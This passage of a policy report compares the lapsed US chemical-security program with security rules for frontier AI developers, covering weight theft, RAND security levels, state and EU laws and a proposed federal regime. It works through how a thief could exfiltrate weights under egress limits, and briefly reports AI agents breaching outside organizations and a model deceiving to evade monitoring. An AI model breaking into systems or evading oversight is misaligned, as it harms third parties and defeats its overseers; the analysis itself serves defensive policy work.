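On September 8, 2026, GAO published a report addressed to Andrew Garbarino, who had succeeded Green as chairman. GAO had begun the work in February 2025, and the report doesn't mention Green's request, so it is unclear whether this is the study he had in mind. Either way, it doesn't answer his question. GAO had no CISA assessment and no usable program data, so it relied mainly on interviews with officials, three trade associations, an industry council and six companies.

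These groups agreed that losing the watchlist checks was the most serious problem. GAO did not choose the companies at random, and all of them had taken part in the program. Still, they had little to gain by exaggerating this loss, since the checks made work for them and cost their competitors very little.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff checked voluntarily and, if necessary, ask Congress for the authority to do it. CISA officials had told GAO in May 2026 that they were exploring whether the agency's existing authority was enough. In August DHS rejected the recommendation. It said that collecting personal data for a voluntary program would raise legal, privacy and resource problems, and that ChemLock and its other services already met the recommendation's intent.

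DHS has a point about privacy. After the intrusion of January 2024, CISA could not directly warn the people whose details it held. DHS's other argument, which offers ChemLock as an answer, is much weaker, because employers cannot learn from ChemLock training who is on a secret list. CISA had also cut back most of ChemLock's on-site assessments by the time DHS made this argument.

### What the lapse can show

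Paul's prediction proved partly wrong within weeks, when companies noticed the loss of the watchlist checks. He may well have been right that the fences would stay up, since an owner gains nothing by tearing one down and nobody has reported that any owner did.

But owners could abandon security staffing more easily than fences. The Congressional Research Service observed in September 2023 that lights, barriers and alarms need trained people to watch them and respond, and that owners might stop paying for those people. Staff time had also been companies' largest cost. An owner can reassign a security officer, let training lapse and leave the alarm screen unwatched without changing how the site looks from the road.

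The number of attacks since the lapse also can't establish whether CFATS reduced the risk. If, as assumed earlier, one successful attack would occur every 20 years without CFATS and one every 40 years with it, the chance of no successful attack in three years is about 86 percent without the program and 93 percent with it.

Better evidence would have to come from the sites. CISA could ask a random sample of 200 formerly covered facilities to let inspectors compare their current security with their last approved plans. At the old rate of 160 inspections a month, this would take about five weeks. Inspectors could also test whether anyone responds when an alarm goes off. Owners who had cut security the most would be the most likely to refuse, so the results would probably make security look better than it was.

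To show that the lapse caused any decline in security, CISA would need a comparison group. Chemical sites on the waterfront are a natural choice because the Coast Guard's security rules for them continued after 2023. If security fell at former CFATS sites but held steady at similar waterfront sites, the lapse would be the most plausible reason. The comparison requires good records from before July 2023 for both groups, and CISA no longer has usable copies of its own. Some owners presumably kept their plans and inspection letters, so a researcher could still rebuild part of the record.

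If CFATS had kept small companies out of the market, as Paul claimed, more of them should have started handling listed chemicals after it ended. CISA's estimate of 200 new facilities in four months doesn't show this, because facilities had regularly entered and left the program while it was in force.

### A law that lapsed and came back

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has also lapsed, but Congress revived it. The act protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. According to Federal News Network, it lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026. Another stopgap spending law, which the President signed on September 2, extends the act into December. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's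 TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives the stopgap law's end date as December 11.

As committee chairman, Paul has also held up a long-term renewal of this law, which otherwise has support from both parties, because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. But he has not been able to end the law as he did CFATS, because its supporters can attach short extensions to bills that fund the whole government, and a senator would have to risk a shutdown to block one.

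CFATS had the same protection until 2014, and its lapse in 2013 ended soon after the government reopened. Industry groups now complain about the information-sharing law's short extensions much as chemical companies once complained about CFATS's. The extensions make planning difficult and have not prevented brief lapses. If the House committee had left the September date in H.R. 4470 and Paul had let the bill pass, CFATS might have gone back to being extended a few months or a year at a time.

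## Security duties on frontier AI developers today

Congress has not passed a counterpart to CFATS for companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to publish how they protect their models and to follow what they publish. The European Union goes further and requires "adequate" protection, but it leaves developers to decide much of what that means.

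### What a developer has to secure

Theft, sabotage and release all have rough equivalents at an AI company. A thief would want the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. Unlike stealing fertilizer, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

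A saboteur would target the training systems. They could alter the data or code to give a model hidden behavior, which the developer would then pass on to its customers.

The AI equivalent of a chemical release is a failure to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. An agent with internet access can break into systems that nobody told it to touch. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists recent breaches involving AI agents among the reasons to expect Congress to take up cybersecurity.

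### The RAND security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) addresses the first of these problems by defining five security levels, each based on the kind of attack it should probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
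| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND attached example measures to each level, much as DHS did in its guidance for chemical plants. But RAND also described the attackers closely enough for a tester to imitate some of them. A developer could give ten professionals several months and $1 million to try to steal its weights. If they succeeded, the developer would know that it was below SL3, and if they failed, it would have some evidence that it had reached that level. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the test would cost 0.2 percent of that revenue. Nobody can test SL5 this way, because only a few governments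 have attackers that capable.

The scale measures only how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. A developer could score well and still give its agents more access to outside systems than it can supervise.

### The main instruments compared

The two American thresholds in the table below are revenue and the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The Illinois entries follow Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as California and New York.

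| Instrument | Coverage | Security required | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | An adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
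| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The attorney general enforces; no required audit | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | An office in the state's financial regulator; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
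| Illinois's SB 315, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in California | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| White House accord of September 29, 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls on models' behavior; nothing specific on weights | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | No legal authority to expire |

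The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Few models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but the firm cites projections that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Computing power is easy to measure in advance, which helps developers know whether a law applies. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with less computing power and stay under the threshold. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission designate models that fall below its threshold.

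The revenue threshold also leaves some very large models without security requirements. In Illinois, a company that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. It does not have to publish a framework, so it has no duty concerning the security of its weights. CFATS ranked sites by danger rather than by business size. A thief choosing between two companies with equally capable models would presumably target the one that spends less on security.

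### Publishing a framework and reaching a level

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a framework to describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A developer must have such practices, publish them and follow them, but the clause sets no minimum standard for them.

A hypothetical example with three developers can illustrate how the existing duty compares with an imaginary rule requiring every developer to reach SL3. In the example, each developer describes its security using RAND's levels, although the state laws do not require this.

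| Developer | Level it published | Level it reached | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Duty to reach SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SL2 | SL2 | Complies | Violates |
| B | SL4 | SL3 | Violates | Complies |
| C | SL3 | SL3 | Complies | Complies |

Developer B protects its weights better than Developer A, but only B risks a fine, because the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties when a company fails to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer would advise B to promise less. Chemical companies had a similar incentive, but DHS could reject a plan if the company promised too little. No state official has to approve an AI developer's framework before it takes effect.

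The laws in California and New York therefore combine a disclosure duty with management-based regulation. Illinois does the same, but from 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor will report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements. This audit could catch B's shortfall, but A would probably pass.

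Illinois will also see only part of what the audits find, because the developer keeps the full report and sends the state a redacted copy. This means Illinois won't hold a collection of security details like CISA's. But if the developer redacts the passages on weight security, state officials will have to rely on the auditor's general conclusion.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. In Illinois, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause, even if it discovered the loss the next day. Officials would probably want to know about the theft long before the spies used the model. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model, so an agent that broke into another company's network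 might go unreported. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

### The European requirement

The EU AI Act comes closer to setting a required level of security. Its cybersecurity clause is a performance standard, but it requires "adequate" protection, which is about as vague as the "sufficient delay" that chemical companies complained about. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail.

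A company that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others it expects. That is close to the attacker in SL3, although the code does not require companies to reach a RAND level. The company then chooses measures that meet the goal and explains them to the AI Office. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

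The code is voluntary and works mainly as management-based regulation, but the underlying duty binds everyone the Act covers. A developer that refuses to sign must still show that its protection is adequate. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A chemical plant that defied a DHS order for 41 days would also have owed more than $1 million at the maximum daily rate.

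The Commission's harder task will be judging what security is adequate. DHS faced the same problem, but the Commission has far fewer companies to examine and much more capable attackers to consider.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* prints most of the wording.

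The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The agreement resembles management-based regulation in form, but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

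The accord does specify one result, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This addresses containment more directly than the state laws' clause on weights. But the four commitments do not mention protecting the weights from theft. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 did include investment in cybersecurity and protection against insiders, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. A signatory to the accord could extend its internal controls to weights, and probably would for commercial reasons, but an auditor who looked only at the four commitments might not check whether it had.

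### The case for disclosure and voluntary commitments

Supporters of the accord hold that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said that several layers of audit and review should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The accord also says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

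The technology industry argues mainly for a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel in December 2026 that differing state requirements complicate operating nationwide. He added that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

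These arguments are stronger against state AI laws in general than against the three on frontier security. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation of a de facto national standard. Illinois differs by requiring audits. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, told Capitol News Illinois that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the audit requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, which few start-ups earn.

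The developers' own interests are also a good argument for disclosure. A developer whose weights are stolen may lose its most valuable asset to a competitor, so it has more reason to prevent theft than the farm-supply depot did. It also knows its systems better than any official and can change its defenses in a week, whereas DHS did not revise its guidance for more than ten years. If a developer has to publish a framework, customers and journalists can compare the framework with others and notice when it gets weaker.

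This works better for ordinary commercial theft than for the worst cases. A model's commercial value falls once the developer releases a better one, but a stolen copy may stay just as useful for planning an attack. The developer also has little financial reason to consider the harm a thief would do to strangers. And publicity may be a weak restraint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors binding rules, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

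### Federal proposals in 2026

The executive branch has begun to review some models before release. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The administration did not publish the underlying framework, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to release it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the thresholds that trigger a review, so that developers would know when one applies. CFATS similarly made its list of chemicals public while keeping the details of each site secret.

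In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Anthropic later gave members of Congress its own draft (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). ARI published its blueprint in August.

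| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | A federal judge, at the department's request | Would override some laws on the same subjects |
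| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, with accredited private firms possibly joining later | Named senior officials, for 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend the order | States could set stricter rules |

Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care, which is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty would be closer to a performance standard than anything in the state laws, but companies might not know what security it required until courts ruled on it.

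Several narrower proposals concern containment. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report any material loss of control over an agent, including in cases that Illinois leaves out. A more restrictive proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to oversee it.

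By early December Congress had passed none of these. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* deals most directly with the problem of Developer A. It would keep the published frameworks but have a federal regulator set minimum standards for them. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would judge separately whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The government could eventually delegate compliance reviews to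 private firms, but it would always judge adequacy itself. If the minimum were SL3, Developer A could no longer comply by promising SL2.

ARI says that no existing law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That fairly describes the three state laws, but it overlooks the EU's cybersecurity clause.

The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' practice and outside research, and could not let the margin of safety fall below the previous cycle's. This rule would stop companies from weakening their commitments when competition gets tougher, but it assumes that someone can measure the margin. If a required precaution proved useless, the regulator would need good evidence to drop it, and DHS never found a reliable way to tell how much a fence or an alarm contributed to security.

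Congress would also have to renew the scheme after nine years, more than twice the longest term CFATS had. GAO would review each part before the deadline, so members would have more information than the Senate had in July 2023. One senator could still object if the renewal came to the floor a day before it was due.

As written, the blueprint would not necessarily require better protection for model weights. Every framework must address five kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking by models, and loss of control, but weight theft is not one of them. The regulator could add it, or could treat securing the weights as part of any safeguard against misuse, since someone who steals a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

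## Designing a similar security regime for frontier AI developers

Mitch and colleagues designed four possible security regimes for AI based on their study of CFATS and other American security regimes. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, though few of them worked at AI companies. The design closest to CFATS is SAFE-AI, a mandatory federal program for developers of high-risk models. The others are an authorization for developers whose models federal agencies use, a certificate from an industry body, and voluntary cooperation with the government.

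The RAND team rated SAFE-AI "high" for expected security and the other three designs lower. These ratings are predictions, based largely on how much power the regulator would have and how many developers it would reach. The team could not say which existing regimes had produced the best security, because too little data was public. A mandatory program may well be the best of the four, but DHS had mandatory powers over chemical plants for 16 years and never determined how much harder its program had made the plants to attack.

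### SAFE-AI step by step

Congress would create SAFE-AI and assign it to a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Department of Commerce office that evaluates models with developers' consent. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds and oversee major enforcement decisions.

| Step | Under SAFE-AI | At the same step under CFATS |
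|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer reports the estimated size of its training runs, the type of model and the source of its computing power | Some owners never reported, and others reported wrong figures |
| Tier | The regulator ranks developers by the computing power they use in training | Almost half the facilities changed tier when DHS revised its formula |
| Security plan | The developer assesses its weaknesses and writes a plan | Owners struggled to tell how much security was enough |
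| Review | The regulator decides whether the plan would achieve the required results | DHS took almost six years to approve its first plan |
| Inspection | Officials visit, interview staff and read quarterly reports, and government testers try to break in | Inspectors compared the site with the plan but did no penetration testing |
| Penalty | A deadline for repairs, then fines, suspension or publicity | DHS rarely fined anyone |

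Registration should be easier than it was for chemicals, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and officials could name most of them already. The regulator could also check the numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the upper limit is:

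246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ operations

A developer that used this many chip-hours but reported a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to account for the rest. GAO found the errors in chemical facilities' reports by redoing their calculations in much the same way.

### Tiers based on computing power

RAND's example thresholds create three tiers.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
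|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A plan to stop attacks by states, regular audits, government break-in tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A plan to meet a prescriptive baseline, and a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Register, meet the baseline and certify compliance |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which puts it in Tier 2, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, which puts it in Tier 1. Placing Grok 4 in the stricter tier seems right, since it is newer and more capable.

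Compute is a worse guide to the capabilities of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less computing power than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had improved the later stage of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems. With the new techniques, a model given $20 million of initial training and $2 million of later training could match one that would otherwise have needed $200 million of initial training and the same amount of later training.

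GPT-4.5 took an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so both models would be in Tier 2. SAFE-AI would have treated GPT-5, a state-of-the-art model on its release, as a medium risk, while requiring stronger protection for the older Grok 3, which used about 4.6 × 10²⁶. These figures are rough. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error that large could move GPT-4.5 into Tier 1. Epoch also expected OpenAI to use more computing power for its next flagship model, so this particular mismatch may not have lasted. But the regulator would still be ranking models by the computing power used to train them, rather than by the capabilities that make them worth stealing.

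Developers and regulators may also disagree about which computing power counts toward a model's tier. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁵. Counted alone, the smaller model falls in Tier 2, although it may have acquired much of the larger one's dangerous capability. DHS faced a similar choice with chemicals and added up all the tanks on a site. An AI regulator could likewise count the computing power behind any model that supplied training data, but it would need a cutoff, since many developers train on text generated by other companies' models.

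Fixed thresholds will also go out of date. Epoch finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would go from the bottom of Tier 2 to the top, a thousandfold increase, in a little over four years. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to have capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A single model trained with all of that capacity would reach the Tier 1 threshold in about 15 hours. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above that threshold by 2030, so Tier 1 would no longer be limited to the few most dangerous ones.

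The bottom of the scale has the opposite problem, because a small developer could easily pay more to guard its model than to train it. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a model at the lower edge of Tier 2 would cost about $98,000, which a university research group could afford. RAND suggests that the baseline might match its level SL3, which is meant to stop ten professionals with $1 million to spend.

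ARI's blueprint avoids this by combining the 10²⁶ threshold with a test of $100 million in yearly training spending. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a 10²⁶-operation run costs about $98 million, so the two tests would cover roughly the same companies today. As computing gets cheaper, the spending test would keep small developers out of the regime. ARI also wants the regulator to revise the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

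Capability is a better measure of a model's danger than computing power, but nobody can test it fully until the model exists, and the weights need protection during training. A regulator could use both measures, much as CFATS gave facilities a preliminary tier and then a final one. Planned computing power would set the preliminary tier before training begins, and tests of the model's capabilities would later set the final tier. The developer would have to keep the preliminary tier's protections in place until the test results came in.

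### Writing and reviewing the plan

A developer in Tier 1 or 2 might have to examine its computer systems, staff practices and suppliers for weaknesses before writing its security plan. With perhaps ten developers in the top tier, the regulator would not face a backlog of thousands, but it could still fall behind because developers change their systems so often. If a review took six months, DHS's best estimate for a chemical plant, and a developer rebuilt its systems every three months, the regulator would approve a plan for systems the developer had already replaced.

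SAFE-AI sets deadlines for developers but none for the regulator, although the regulator's delays also do harm. Mitch and colleagues report that when the federal program for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services it had not approved. The AI regulator could approve a developer's security goals and the limits the developer promises to respect, such as how many people can copy the weights. The developer could then change its software freely and would need a new review only before loosening one of those limits.

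The baseline also depends on technical standards that the government had not written when RAND published the plan. RAND compared 126 measures from its security levels SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found no formal standard for several, such as monitoring every program that interacts with the weights. Chemical companies waited years for DHS to build the watchlist check that standard 12 required. Congress could avoid repeating this by having each AI duty take effect only once the government has published the standard for it.

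The security plans would also be worth stealing. SAFE-AI would collect them along with scans for software weaknesses and quarterly reports on attempted intrusions, and a foreign intelligence service could use these together to decide where to begin an attack. Officials could instead read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises and keep only a hash of each approved version. This would be much easier with so few developers than it would have been with thousands of chemical plants.

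### A worked example: stopping a state from stealing the weights

One of RAND's example standards would require developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights. Like "deter cyber sabotage", it specifies a result but not how to achieve it. A plan could make it more concrete by limiting how much data can leave the servers that run the model.

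Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the developer keeps them on 1,000 servers. Each server normally sends out one gigabyte of answers a day. The developer limits each to two, which leaves room for busy days but also lets a thief who controls a server smuggle out one gigabyte daily. The time needed to copy everything would be:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days from one server

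2,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes a day = 20 days from 100 servers

If the security team finds such an intruder within ten days, the thief who controls 100 servers leaves with half the file. But someone could first shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. The theft would then take five days, and the same security team would be too late. The defense works under nearly the same condition as a fence around a chlorine tank:

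time the thief needs to copy the weights > time the developer needs to notice and cut the connection

A limit on the developer's total traffic would protect the weights much less. If the developer allowed two terabytes a day across all 1,000 servers and customers used one terabyte, a thief with access to enough of the servers could use the rest to take the full-size file in two days.

The rest of the plan would have to cover ways around the limit.

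| Part of the plan | What an inspector could test | What would remain a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud companies | Search the storage systems for copies missing from the list | Whether every partner has disclosed its copies |
| A short list of people who can read the weights | Ask staff who are not on the list to try | Whether a foreign service could recruit or threaten someone who is |
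| Limits on outgoing data | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size | Whether a state knows a route that nobody has tested |
| Alarms and a team that can cut connections | Stage an unannounced theft and time the response | Whether a more skillful thief would trigger the alarm |
| Chips that keep the weights encrypted while in use | Check that the protection is on | Whether someone tampered with the chips before delivery |

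Some of these controls are still immature. Mitch and colleagues noted that chips with such encryption were already in use, but nobody had deployed the technology at the scale needed to train and run frontier models. They also found no established standard for limiting outgoing data. A regulator that demanded every measure in the table at once would probably have to accept promises in place of some of them.

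Mitch and colleagues propose that government testers from CISA or the National Security Agency try to break in, using classified knowledge of how states attack. A CISA team once spent about eight months testing a single federal agency, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. Testing ten developers that thoroughly every year would take about seven full-time teams:

10 developers × 8 months ÷ 12 ≈ 7

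That is feasible, though Mitch and colleagues report that government testers were already short-staffed and that CISA's group had shrunk in early 2025.

A successful test break-in would be excellent evidence that the security plan had failed, but a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the plan works. If a team as skilled as a state's would succeed one time in five, a single test would find nothing 80 percent of the time. Government testers also may not bribe an engineer's relatives or plant an employee years in advance, as a foreign intelligence service might.

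SAFE-AI would also collect figures such as the average time a developer takes to detect an intrusion. This is closer to a measure of results than anything DHS had for most chemical sites. But a developer can only time the intrusions it notices, so one that misses the most skillful intruders could still report an excellent average. Staged thefts avoid this problem because the testers know when each theft began.

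Companies cannot check their staff for ties to foreign intelligence services without government help. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a federal agency screen people in sensitive roles and give the company a pass or fail result. They also consider full security clearances, but these require US citizenship. A pass or fail result is quick, but an innocent engineer could lose their job without explanation, so the agency would need an appeals process. It should also collect each person's contact details so it can warn them directly if someone breaks into its records.

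### Penalties

Under SAFE-AI, a developer that failed an audit would first get time to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it would face fines. RAND's example fines range from $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports to $10 million plus $5 million a day for the worst failures.

A fine of $5 million a day is 200 times the most that DHS could fine a chemical plant, but it equals less than an hour of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day.

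Suppose fixing a serious weakness would delay a new model by 30 days and lower the company's revenue by 5 percent in the meantime. The delay would cost about $193 million, while 30 days of fines would come to $160 million. A company that compared only these two amounts would release the model and pay the fines. It might decide differently if it also counted the risk of losing its weights or facing a suspension.

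RAND's plan would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. For Anthropic at the May rate, the cap would be $940 million, which the company would reach after about 186 days. The cap protects small firms, but it would also protect companies that spend heavily and earn little. A new company could spend $490 million of its investors' money on a model as large as Grok 4 while earning $20 million a year. Its total fines could never exceed $400,000, however badly it guarded the weights. Basing the cap on revenue or training costs, whichever is higher, would fix this.

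The regulator could also halt training or deployment. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on would be as hard to justify as closing a chemical plant, so developers might not believe the threat. A threat to stop a developer from training its next model would be more credible, because existing customers would keep their service while the developer would still fall behind competitors.

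SAFE-AI would also publish the names of developers that fail to comply. Embarrassment may well work better than a fine on a company that depends on its customers' trust. But a notice that a developer still has weak access controls would be useful to thieves, so the regulator should withhold details of the weaknesses until the developer has fixed them.

### How AI developers differ from chemical plants

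CFATS covered more than 3,000 sites, while a frontier AI program might cover a dozen companies. The smaller number makes flexible standards far more workable, because officials could get to know each developer's systems and test them every year. But a small industry can also gain influence over its regulator. The developers employ most of the experts, and an examiner may hope to work for one of them. ARI proposes rotating examination teams and restricting moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These restrictions would help but make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more at a developer.

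A thief can use a stolen ton of fertilizer only once, but can copy stolen model weights for others, and nobody can recover every copy. DHS gave facilities that missed deadlines between three weeks and a year to finish their work, and any one of them might have escaped attack in that time. A developer whose access controls fail for a weekend may permanently lose control of its model. This risk favors fixed requirements that developers must meet before training starts, with little extra time for those who miss them.

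The danger from one stolen copy of a model may also fade. Epoch AI finds that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, as developers publish the weights of other models that have caught up. A regulator should therefore let developers remove an old model from the strictest tier once anyone can download an equally capable one, much as depots left CFATS after selling their chemicals. But even a few months' lead may make theft worthwhile for a state that wants a model as good as its rival's.

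AI developers also face stronger attackers than chemical plants did. A plant mainly had to hold off a small group until the police arrived, but a developer may face a foreign intelligence service that can keep trying for years. A company cannot reasonably guarantee that it will keep such an attacker out. This is a reason to base penalties on whether a developer followed its own security plan, rather than simply on whether a state got in. It also means that the government has to supply part of the defense, including threat warnings, security testers and background checks on staff.

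AI security controls may go out of date within months. That favors performance standards, which allow a developer to replace a weak control immediately. But the regulator would have to keep its guidance current, which DHS did not do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun publishing early drafts of AI standards to speed up its work, although Mitch and colleagues warn that rushing could entrench poor methods before better ones emerge.

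Chemical security was also designed to stop human attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Fences and background checks do little to prevent such attacks, which came from inside the developers' own operations. RAND's plan, which predates the incidents, concentrates on protecting developers' systems from theft, misuse and compromise.

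The program would need a separate standard for containing agents, with limits on which outside systems an agent can reach during training and tests. The limits on outgoing data would also help, though an agent can do damage with a few short commands that stay under a daily cap. Developers would also have to report agents that break into other organizations, even if their own systems are unharmed.

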